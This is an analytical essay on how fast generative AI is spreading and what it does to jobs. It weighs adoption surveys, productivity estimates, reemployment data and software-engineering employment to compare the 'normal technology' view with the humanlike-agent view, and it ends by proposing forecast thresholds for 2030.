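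Asking whether people used AI in the last week excludes most of these one-off users. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55% of workers in March 2026 had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks. Of those, 30% had not used it in the last week, and 24% had used it every day. So a little under 39% of all workers were weekly users, and 13% were daily users.

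The share of working hours spent using AI reflects both how many people use it and how much they use it. The most useful series comes from a quarterly US survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Narayanan and Kapoor cited its August 2024 results in their essay. The share for August 2026 is 5.3%, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the survey.

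Hours of use don't measure what people use AI for. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which of those AI regularly helped with. The paper describes current adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but the highest share for any single task was 61%, for reading documents for technical information. For some physical tasks, such as driving trucks or taking specimens from patients, the share was zero.

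The most important measure for the normal-technology view is whether organisations have rearranged their work around AI. Nobody has a simple number for this, but the available evidence suggests that few have gone far. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent AI users told the polling company Gallup they spent less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in how much they collaborated. In the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks.

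How fast AI seems to be spreading depends on which of these measures one uses. The first row below uses Wham's figures. The others use the Bick, Blandin and Deming survey, as reported in the tracker and in *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a summary on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog.

| Measure (United States) | 2024 | 2026 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
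| Adults who have ever used generative AI | 45% | 75% (November) | +30 |
| Workers who used it for work last week | 28.2% | 39.2% (second quarter) | +11 |
| Working hours with AI help | 4.1% | 5.3% (August) | +1.2 |
| Working hours saved | 1.6% | 2.1% (August) | +0.5 |

Most of the growth in hours seems to have come from new users, since Bick and colleagues found that the average person using AI at work spent about as many hours a week on it in May 2026 as in late 2024. That average could hide heavier use by experienced users if newcomers use AI lightly. The same study found that experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, and that people who learn it for one kind of work tend to carry it over to others. This fits the learning curve Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but it also suggests that most workers will move past shallow use.

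### Why the surveys disagree

The newest figures in the Bick, Blandin and Deming series are lower than the previous ones. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that in May 2026, 45.2% of workers used AI for their jobs and it helped with 6.3% of working hours. By August these figures had fallen to 40.5% and 5.3%. With roughly 3,500 employed people in each round, chance alone would rarely produce a fall of nearly five points, although an online panel has other sources of error. The time of year may have contributed, since the series is not seasonally adjusted. The share of hours saved, reported in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming), also dipped in the third quarter of 2025, from 1.81% to 1.75%, and then rose to 2.16% by early 2026. It would be unwise to conclude much from the August figures before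 the next round or two.

Different surveys also give different answers to what looks like the same question. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that 28% of US employees used AI at least weekly, about 11 points below the figure from Bick and colleagues for the second quarter. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* cites a Pew Research Center estimate from October 2025 that roughly one in five workers used AI on the job. A month later, the Bick, Blandin and Deming survey found 40.7%. With differences this large, it is risky to measure a trend by comparing an early figure from one survey with a later figure from another.

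All these surveys miss some use. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* points out that respondents may not count AI inside other tools, such as autocomplete. Records kept by AI companies would catch some of this use, and Anthropic publishes an Economic Index based on conversations with its model Claude. But such records cover only people who use the product, and it is hard to tell from a conversation what job the user is doing. Bick and colleagues note that classifiers put more than 15% of chats in OpenAI's data under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this task. Across their own survey and the data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, no two sources had a correlation above 0.4 on which tasks people use AI for.

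Surveys of firms give a third set of estimates. The Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses about AI every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share that said they had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The share then jumped to about 18%, mostly because the Bureau had changed its question from the use of AI in "producing goods or services" to its use in "any of its business functions".

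*The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026. After an executive order, it now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". A forecast based on this series needs a rule for what happens when the wording changes.

Measured adoption also depends on whether firms are weighted by size. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) put adoption at about 18% of firms at the end of 2025, while a survey of senior executives gave 78% after weighting firms by number of employees. TechInformed explained the gap by noting that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but 56.2% of employment. Weighting can explain only part of the gap, because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weighted the Census Bureau's own data by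 employment and the figure rose from 18% to only 32%. The rest must come from differences in the surveys' respondents and questions.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, and that more than two thirds of the executives used it regularly. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, under 4% of a 40-hour week. AI use in these countries seems to be widespread but light, as it is among American workers.

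### The dispute over the speed of diffusion

People who think AI is spreading at record speed often cite ChatGPT first. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix, and concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. It also finds that technologies in general have been spreading faster over time, so a new record would not by itself be abnormal.

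In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call the well-known chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months the most misleading claim about rapid adoption. The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until a person's friends have joined. It also includes Spotify, which at first required an invitation, and Netflix, which started with a limited catalogue and charged a subscription. It leaves out ChatGPT's slower growth afterward, which apparently took a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. Above all, two months is too short for the difficult parts of diffusion to begin.

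They argue that "deployment is not diffusion". To judge diffusion, we need to know how many people use a capability, for how long, and for what. They give the example of "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI added these to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

This example clearly shows that far more people can have access to a capability than use it, but it is weaker evidence that the gap must take long to close. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it added a switcher that automatically chose a thinking model when a question seemed to need one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use of these models rose dramatically, and users had not needed to learn anything. The barrier had been a menu that most people ignored, and a product team removed it in one release. That fits their view that turning models into products is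 a separate and difficult stage, but it does not support the idea that every stage has to move at the speed at which people change their habits.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, wrote the reply for the AI Futures Project. He described AI as apparently "the fastest-spreading technology ever" and cited several studies to show that professionals already used it for serious work. In one, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which he said matched what he saw among colleagues in the San Francisco area. In another, use among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. Among programmers surveyed, 62% already used AI to help them code, and among government employees surveyed, 51% used it daily or several times a week.

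When statistics show that many professionals in a high-risk field use AI, Narayanan and Kapoor ask what they use it for, since most tasks even in those fields are mundane. The American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors used AI, but it counted software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor think doctors should explore this use, because even an unreliable AI can help find errors.

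The figures of 76% and 12% can hardly both be the share of all doctors who use AI to help with diagnosis, so the two surveys must have used different questions or sampled different doctors. The two sides may disagree less about what doctors do than about what it means. Alexander's example is of doctors who type in a treatment plan and ask whether the AI sees any red flags, which is the kind of error-checking that Narayanan and Kapoor consider sensible. Alexander sees this as a deep and intimate use of AI, while they see a careful professional with a new tool. It would be more informative to ask a random sample of doctors how many patients' treatment they had changed in the past week because of something an AI told them.

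Alexander also objects to measuring a technology's importance by the time people spend using it. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, he says, and a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. This is a good objection to using hours to measure AI's influence, but a weaker one when the question is whether AI is changing most people's work. It would be hard for AI to transform an economy if it helped with only one working hour in 20, unless it also did a lot of unsupervised work.

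### From working hours to productivity

In the slides for his World Bank talk, Narayanan converted the share of working hours into an effect on labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. His range of 0.5 to 3.5% of hours became a gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The calculation is a single multiplication:

**productivity gain ≈ share of hours with AI help × share of time saved in those hours**

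The two ranges imply that AI saves a quarter of the time, since 0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125% and 3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%. The same method gives a larger estimate with the newest data, and an even larger one with the time savings workers report.

| Data | Share of hours with AI help | Time saved in those hours | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, low | 0.5% | 25% | 0.125% |
| August 2024, high | 3.5% | 25% | 0.875% |
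| August 2026, same assumption | 5.3% | 25% | 1.3% |
| August 2026, workers' own reports | 5.3% | 40% | 2.1% |

The newest figures are above the top of Narayanan's range, but much of the difference comes from better measurement. In a revised version of the original study, Bick, Blandin and their co-author had already raised the 2024 estimate to between 1 and 5% of hours. In the series measured consistently since late 2024, the share has risen from 4.1% to 5.3%, an increase of less than a third in under two years.

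The last column also shows a level, not a yearly growth rate. If AI saves 2.1% of working hours both this year and next, it adds nothing to next year's productivity growth. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, time savings rose from 1.62% to 2.16% of hours. Even if every saved hour had gone into extra output, the increase would have added only about half a percentage point to that year's productivity growth.

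Workers differ very widely around these averages. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 55% of workers did not use AI even once a month. Another 9% said that AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. The survey can't show whether everyone else will follow the 9%, as a forecaster who expects fast change might argue, because those workers may have jobs that suit AI unusually well.

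### Comparison with personal computers and the internet

Comparing AI with earlier technologies at the same age requires a start date for each. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, counts from the first mass-market version. For personal computers (PCs) this was the IBM PC, released in August 1981, and for generative AI it was ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

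This is a reasonable rule, but other starting dates would change the result. The PC would look slower if measured from 1977, when the Apple II went on sale, and AI would look slower if measured from 2020, when OpenAI offered its GPT-3 model to developers.

About 40% of American adults used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's release, while about 20% used PCs three years after the IBM PC's release. The gap was much smaller at work. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* summarised early results showing that 28% of workers used AI in their jobs after two years, compared with about 25% for PCs at a similar stage.

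Newer data better support the claim that AI is being taken up quickly. The revised working paper concluded that AI had spread at work as fast as the PC, and the published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, with data from late 2024, concluded that it had spread faster. By August 2026, the tracker estimated that AI had reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time PCs took.

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this comparison leaves out how many hours people use each technology and what it costs them, since a PC was expensive and a chatbot can be free. Allowing for both, they thought AI adoption could quite possibly have been much slower than PC adoption. The objection about hours is strong, and answering it would require figures for how long office workers in the 1980s spent at their PCs.

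The objection about price is weaker. As Alexander says, if AI spreads fast only because it is cheap, it still spreads fast. But a low price helps explain why people try AI so readily, and it gives less reason to expect them to reorganise their work as readily.

In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), Vinsel, a scholar of technology, argues that people are adopting AI in an entirely ordinary way. Early users show others what is possible, the others try it, and most people wait until a tool is obviously useful and easy to explain. This description seems accurate, but the same process could take three years or thirty, so it doesn't settle the argument about speed.

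The tracker's threefold speed-up wouldn't settle the question either. Electricity took about 40 years to raise productivity, so if AI went through *every* stage of diffusion three times as fast, it would take about 13. That would be uncomfortably fast for the view that diffusion takes decades, but far slower than *AI 2027* predicts.

### Why early data cannot fix the final level

Adoption of a new technology usually follows an S-curve. It starts slowly, speeds up as people copy each other, and levels off when most of those who will ever use the technology are using it. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

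**share at time t = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))**

Here K is the ceiling, r sets how steep the curve is, and m is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling. Early on, a steep curve with a low ceiling can look almost the same as a gentler curve with a high ceiling.

Early figures on AI use can fit very different long-run outcomes. The share of working hours with AI help, for example, was 4.1% in late 2024 and 6.3% in May 2026. An S-curve with a ceiling of 10% passes exactly through both points, and so does one with a ceiling of 50%. These curves are illustrations, not forecasts, but under the first AI would remain a useful aid for a small part of the working week, while under the second it would eventually help with half of all work.

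| Date | Ceiling of 10% | Ceiling of 50% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 4.1% | 4.1% | 0 |
| August 2025 | 5.2% | 5.1% | 0.1 |
| May 2026 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 0 |
| May 2027 | 7.6% | 8.3% | 0.7 |
| May 2028 | 8.5% | 10.7% | 2.2 |
| May 2030 | 9.5% | 17.0% | 7.5 |
| May 2035 | 10.0% | 35.9% | 25.9 |

The first curve passed its halfway point in mid-2025, and the second will reach its halfway point in mid-2032. But a year after the last data point, the curves are still only 0.7 points apart, which is less than the one-point drop in the survey between May and August 2026. The figures are too noisy for anyone to tell the curves apart much before 2028.

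People often mistake a short-term fluctuation for a sign that adoption has peaked. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart, based on the Census Bureau's survey, in which AI use by large firms seemed to be falling. When Willison redrew the chart a year later, the survey's broader question showed that use by firms with at least 250 employees had risen from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

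The ceiling can also move. Better models can do more kinds of work, which may raise the share of hours in which AI is worth using. Fitting a curve to data from 2024 to 2026 assumes that AI won't improve after that. The AI Futures Project would object to this assumption, with some justification. But Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that many ceilings have nothing to do with the model. Bick and colleagues found that clerical and administrative workers used AI less than experts' predictions about the technology would suggest, and thought that privacy and compliance rules might be part of the reason.

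### Thresholds for each view

How deeply people use AI and how quickly they take up something new are better tests of the two views than how many people have ever used AI or use it every week. Nearly everyone came to use the internet, which is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of a normal technology, so widespread use of AI would do little to separate the two views. The thresholds below are proposals for 2030, and the latest figures are for the United States except in the last row.

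| Measure | Latest figure | Favours the normal-technology view | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours with AI help | 5.3% | Below 10% | Above 30% |
| Detailed work tasks for which over 70% of workers use AI | None | Under 5% of tasks | Over a third of tasks |
| AI-using firms that use it in more than three business functions | 43% | Below 60% | Above 90% |
| Chatbot users who, a year after its release, use a major new capability on a given day, if they must choose it themselves | Under 1% (2025) | Under 10% | Above 50% |

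The 30% threshold in the first row is deliberately high. Even the S-curve with a ceiling of 50% reaches only 17% by May 2030, so a result above 30% would mean that adoption had outpaced its earlier trend. The first two measures would miss an AI agent that does a job alone. The row on business functions helps to catch such agents, because a firm that handed a whole function to them would still report using AI there.

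Some of these figures may be informative well before 2030. Federal Reserve economists (2026) found that the share of firms planning in early 2025 to use AI within six months closely matched the share using it by the end of June. The U.S. Census Bureau still asks businesses about their plans. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and between 20 and 23% expected to be using it six months later. A sudden jump in planned use would be an early sign that the pace was changing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) also announces a non-profit laboratory that will study the pace of diffusion and what holds it back.

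Slow uptake is weaker evidence for the normal-technology view than fast uptake is against it, because in *AI 2027* most offices could still look ordinary shortly before the transformation reached them. Suppose the chance of AI helping with fewer than 10% of working hours in 2030 is 50% on the normal-technology view and 35% on the humanlike-agent view. An undecided reader who saw this result should become only 59% confident in the normal-technology view. If the chances of a figure above 30% are 3% and 25% respectively, seeing that result instead should lower the reader's confidence to about 11%.

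## What employment data can show

People who hold either view expect AI to take over tasks and put some workers out of a job. They also expect those workers to find other jobs until developers build strong AGI, which could do the new jobs too.

A wave of layoffs would fit either view. A better indicator is reabsorption, the share of laid-off workers who find other jobs.

### Whether displaced workers find new jobs

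Every two years, the US government counts "long-tenured displaced workers". The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) defines them as people aged 20 or over who had held a job for at least three years and lost or left it because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position.

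The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports that 3.3 million people lost long-held jobs in the three years to December 2025, 746,000 (about 29%) more than in the previous survey. Yet 66.1% of them had work again in January 2026, about the same as the 65.7% that the Bureau's *Worker Displacement* (2024) reported for January 2024.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this result. AI 2027 would also predict it as long as nobody has built strong AGI, so for now it gives an undecided reader little reason to favor either view. The measure becomes informative if the share starts to fall.

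The unemployment rate is a poorer guide. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reported that the rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, although the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month and economists had expected a gain of over 90,000. One economist's explanation was that an ageing workforce and lower immigration have reduced the number of new jobs the country needs. The rate also leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work. In the displacement survey, 17.0% of the men and 14.3% of the women had left the labour force, about the same as two years before.

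Displaced workers' new jobs may also be insecure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported that displaced workers aged 35 and over take about five weeks longer to find a job, and that the job they find is also exposed to AI. If AI then displaced the same people again, that would look like an early stage of what the humanlike-agent view predicts, even if the official reemployment rate did not fall.

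A few years without many layoffs may reflect the business cycle more than the effects of AI. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers, but finds that companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers because of automation.

### The decide-execute-deliver model of software engineering

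Software engineering is a natural place to look first for signs that AI is displacing skilled workers, because AI is especially good at programming, engineers adopted it quickly, and few regulations limit its use. In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that if AI has not caused mass layoffs in software engineering, most other professions are probably even safer.

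Narayanan and Kapoor divide an engineer's work into three layers. Engineers *decide* what to build, which includes framing the problem and writing a specification. They *execute* by designing and writing the software. They *deliver* it by testing it, fitting it into existing systems, maintaining it and answering for what it does. AI has shrunk the middle layer. The outer layers require a deep understanding of the code and the business, and Narayanan and Kapoor think these layers' resistance to automation "will not be overcome by capability improvements alone".

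Part of their case is that writing code never took up most of the job. Studies put its share of developers' time at anything from 9 to 61%. At Microsoft, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger of a study of about 6,000 developers, reading and writing code took about 15% of the day, debugging 14% and running tests 8%. If AI did part of the job instantly, and engineers spent the time they saved on more of the rest, each engineer's output would rise to

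**1 / (1 − share of time saved)**

times its old level. Removing the 15% gives a multiple of 1.18, which is useful but hardly revolutionary. But coding agents can also debug and run tests, even though testing belongs to the deliver layer in the model. Removing all three activities saves 37% of the time and gives a multiple of 1.59.

The effect on jobs depends on how much more software customers buy. If each engineer produces 59% more software and customers buy 30% more, employers need 18% fewer engineers (1.30 / 1.59 = 0.82). If customers buy twice as much, employers need 26% more engineers (2.00 / 1.59 = 1.26).

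Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand to grow enough to sustain employment. Mechanisation reduced the number of farm jobs because people can eat only so much, but demand for software seems far from its limit. Past employment data support this expectation. DeLong notes in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development* that the United States had about 500,000 computer programmers in 1995, who did the narrow job of turning specifications into code. Programming tools then improved enormously, yet by 2025 the country had 2.25 million software developers, whose job is broader, as well as 250,000 programmers.

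In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the prediction that AI will let lawyers make their own legal software, giving the world far more software without the need for more engineers. They write, "Maybe. But we'll bet against it." People had the same hopes for the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and were disappointed, because the hard part was making good decisions and being accountable for them, not the syntax.

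The model describes the present better than it describes a world with strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that limits on AI's capability are not why the outer layers resist it, but they also say that shipping critical software unchecked would be reckless because today's AI is so unreliable, which is a limit on capability. If AI became reliable, they would rely on laws and norms to keep people in charge. They also expect that when AI learns to make one kind of decision, human judgement will move to harder ones, with no upper limit. Strong AGI could by definition make those harder decisions too. The model therefore assumes that strong AGI is not coming soon, so it cannot be evidence for that assumption.

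### How many programmers there would have been without AI

Testing whether AI has already affected programmers' jobs requires an estimate of how many of these jobs there would have been without it. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a paper by two Federal Reserve economists, estimates this for occupations in which programming is an important skill. These "coders" make up about 3.7% of American workers.

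Crane and Soto first asked how coder employment would have changed if every industry had kept the same proportion of coders as it grew or shrank. If half of all coders work in an industry that grows by 2% and the other half work in one that doesn't grow, coder employment should rise by 1%. If it falls by 2% instead, the three-point gap is due to something about coding itself rather than growth or decline in those industries.

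They then tested whether this gap began to grow faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before the release and about 1% a year after it. Adjusted for the industries' own growth, the slowdown was about 3 percentage points a year. They found no consistent change when they repeated the test on the occupations least exposed to AI.

After three years, the slowdown had left roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs than there would otherwise have been. Crane and Soto warn against reading this as 500,000 jobs lost. The number of coders was still rising, and they expect that most people who might have become coders found other work. Their method also leaves out any jobs AI creates elsewhere by making the economy more productive.

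It is less clear that AI caused the slowdown. Comparing coders with their own industries controls for anything that affects a whole industry, such as higher interest rates or a fall in demand for online services after the pandemic, but not for a 2022 change in tax law that made software developers in particular more expensive to employ. The results also lose statistical significance in about half the specifications when Crane and Soto somewhat broaden or narrow their definition of a coder. A formal test puts the break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, although the gap widened most from mid-2024.

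Pandemic over-hiring may explain why the software industry looks so weak to people who work in it. Employment at software companies grew by over 10% a year between early 2020 and late 2022, then stopped growing. Even so, by mid-2025 employment across the industries that rely most on coders was about where it would have been if pre-pandemic growth had continued.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

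Total employment can look healthy while one group does badly. The best-known evidence of this is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a payroll company. The paper tracks the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% after November 2022 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

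Employment fell among young workers in exposed jobs because firms hired fewer of them. Those already in the jobs were not leaving or losing them more often than before. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI substitutes for textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has, and complements knowledge that comes with experience.

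The first version of the study appeared in August 2025 and drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2026). The economists answer some of these criticisms well in the revised version. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. It also barely changes when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, although that measure relies on pre-2020 data and may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. It is more persuasive that the gap kept widening after interest rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

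Other objections still have force:

- Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this halves the estimated decline in the most exposed group, from 18 to 9 percentage points. AI may be best at graduate work, in which case the adjustment removes part of its real effect, but something else may have gone wrong in the market for graduates.
- Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic. Of the 30 points by which they have since fallen behind, about 13 only cancelled that boom.
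- Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's much more representative American Community Survey, where it was too small to distinguish from zero.

Large employers have probably been hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI. It is still unclear how far this is true of the whole country and how much of it is due to AI. Both the normal-technology view and the humanlike-agent view predict slower hiring in some places, so even a firm answer would be little evidence for one over the other.

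Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in exposed ones, so total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at the firms studied fell by about 2%. Employment in every older age group grew, in one case by 11%. Less exposed work seems to have absorbed many, but not all, of the young people who might have gone into exposed jobs. The figures count jobs and do not follow individuals, so they can't show where the rest went.

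Other research finds little effect. Crane and Soto report that Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 study, which used Danish records, found little sign that generative AI use had changed wages or employment. An analysis published by the Yale Budget Lab on 14 October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). These results conflict less than they seem to with the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, which also found no widespread displacement. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of that study's sample, so even a large effect on them would barely change the total.

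Software jobs showed the same age divide in autumn 2026. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported that American job listings for software developers had risen by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers had fallen by 20%. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that engineers remain in demand, but it is unclear where experienced engineers will come from if nobody trains new ones.

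### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Layoff announcements are worse evidence than hiring figures, though they get more attention. The share of job cuts attributed to AI depends heavily on who asks. The national figures below come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs and counts the job cuts employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the totals. The numbers for AI come from *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026) and, for October, from *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor supply the New York figures.

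| Source and period | Cuts blamed on AI | All cuts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices, March 2025 to May 2026 | 46 | about 25,000 | 0.2% |
| US announcements, October 2026 | about 1,200 | 43,994 | 3% |
| US announcements, November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| US announcements, January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

New York requires firms to give notice of mass layoffs, and in March 2025 it added a box to the form for "technological innovation or automation". More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026, only the coffee maker Nespresso had. The periods and definitions differ from Challenger's, but that can hardly explain a hundredfold difference. A more plausible explanation is that companies have different reasons to mention AI in each place. Telling investors that AI is replacing staff may please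 them, but ticking the box on a government form doesn't benefit the company and might cause it trouble.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "AI washing" for blaming AI for ordinary job cuts. When the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, its founder cited AI. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure, and a data scientist there reported "very limited gains in productivity". Snap also cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs, but an activist investor had already demanded savings. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble.

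Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a *Harvard Business Review* survey of over 1,000 executives, in which 21% reported large workforce cuts in anticipation of AI and another 39% reported smaller ones. Only 2% reported large cuts because of AI they were already using. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that executives have fallen for a misleading story. They may be right, but Crane and Soto point out that a firm that expects AI to replace workers soon has good reason to stop hiring now, because hiring and firing are both expensive. One way to test whether the executives were misled would be to survey the same firms in three years and see how many had to hire people again.

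New York's forms and the executive survey are good evidence against the claim that AI is already causing mass layoffs. They are much weaker evidence that AI has no effect on jobs, because employers can shrink their workforce without laying anyone off. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and say layoffs are the wrong place to look for AI's effect on jobs.

Commenting on the November figures, Challenger's chief revenue officer said that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI and tying it to long-term plans for how they work, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble's plan, for example, would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030. A plan like this is easier to check than a vague reference to efficiency. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour-data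 company Lightcast advise employers who cite AI to name the work it changes.

Even at face value, these cuts are small for an economy with more than 150 million jobs. The total for the first 11 months of 2026 is less than one job in a thousand. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Goldman's count of 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres. But a laid-off insurance clerk will not necessarily become an electrician, so a net gain in jobs does not mean that the people who were laid off have found work.

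### Exposure scores and slow statistics

Most of these studies depend on a score for how exposed each occupation is to AI. One widely used score came from asking GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, which tasks a language model could help with. This score measures what AI might do. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so its answers drew on little information about later systems. Another score, from Anthropic's Economic Index, measures actual use, but only by Claude's customers.

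Crane and Soto compared the two scores by looking at the most exposed fifth of employment on each. About 10% of workers were in the top group on both scores, and nearly 19% were in it on only one. Two studies of "exposed workers" may therefore cover largely different people. Coders are an exception, because almost all of them are in the top group on both scores. This is another reason to use software engineering as the main case.

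Neither score shows whether a particular worker's employer uses AI. Researchers can instead compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't, but adopters differ from other firms in many ways. If a firm was already growing quickly when it bought AI tools, its growth will make AI look good for employment.

The most reliable statistics are slow or lack detail. The displacement survey comes out every two years, and the monthly household survey includes too few people to give reliable estimates for groups as narrow as 24-year-old accountants. Payroll records are faster and far more detailed. But the ADP sample contains few firms with fewer than ten employees, and because it follows the same firms throughout, it leaves out start-ups. If young engineers are joining or founding small new companies, the payroll study will miss those jobs and show only that large firms did not hire them.

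### Two forecasts for 2030

The first forecast concerns reabsorption:

*Will fewer than 55% of the long-tenured workers displaced in 2027–2029 have jobs in January 2030, even though US real GDP was at least 2% higher in the fourth quarter of 2029 than a year earlier?*

The Bureau of Labor Statistics should publish the answer around August 2030, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes GDP. The latest reemployment figure is 66.1%, so the threshold allows for an ordinary weak period in the job market. The GDP condition is meant to exclude recessions, when displaced workers struggle to find jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. Output and jobs fall together in a recession, but if AI were doing the work, output should keep growing while displaced workers stayed unemployed. Excluding periods of high unemployment instead would be a mistake, because strong AGI might cause high unemployment.

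This forecast would miss people who never got a first job, and it would count an engineer who now drives a taxi as reemployed. The second forecast therefore tests Narayanan and Kapoor's bet directly:

*Will the average number of software developers and computer programmers employed in the United States be at least 25% lower in 2030 than in 2026?*

The source is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual household survey averages, which should be available in early 2031. If the Bureau changes its occupational categories, the forecaster should use the closest match. The number would have to fall by about 7% a year for four years to reach the threshold. If it instead grew by 1% a year, the rate Crane and Soto found after ChatGPT's release, it would end up 4% higher.

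The probabilities below are illustrations.

| Forecast | Answer | Probability, normal-technology view | Probability, humanlike-agent view | Confidence in normal-technology view, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reemployment below 55% while GDP grows | Yes | 0.02 | 0.12 | 14% |
| Reemployment below 55% while GDP grows | No | 0.98 | 0.88 | 53% |
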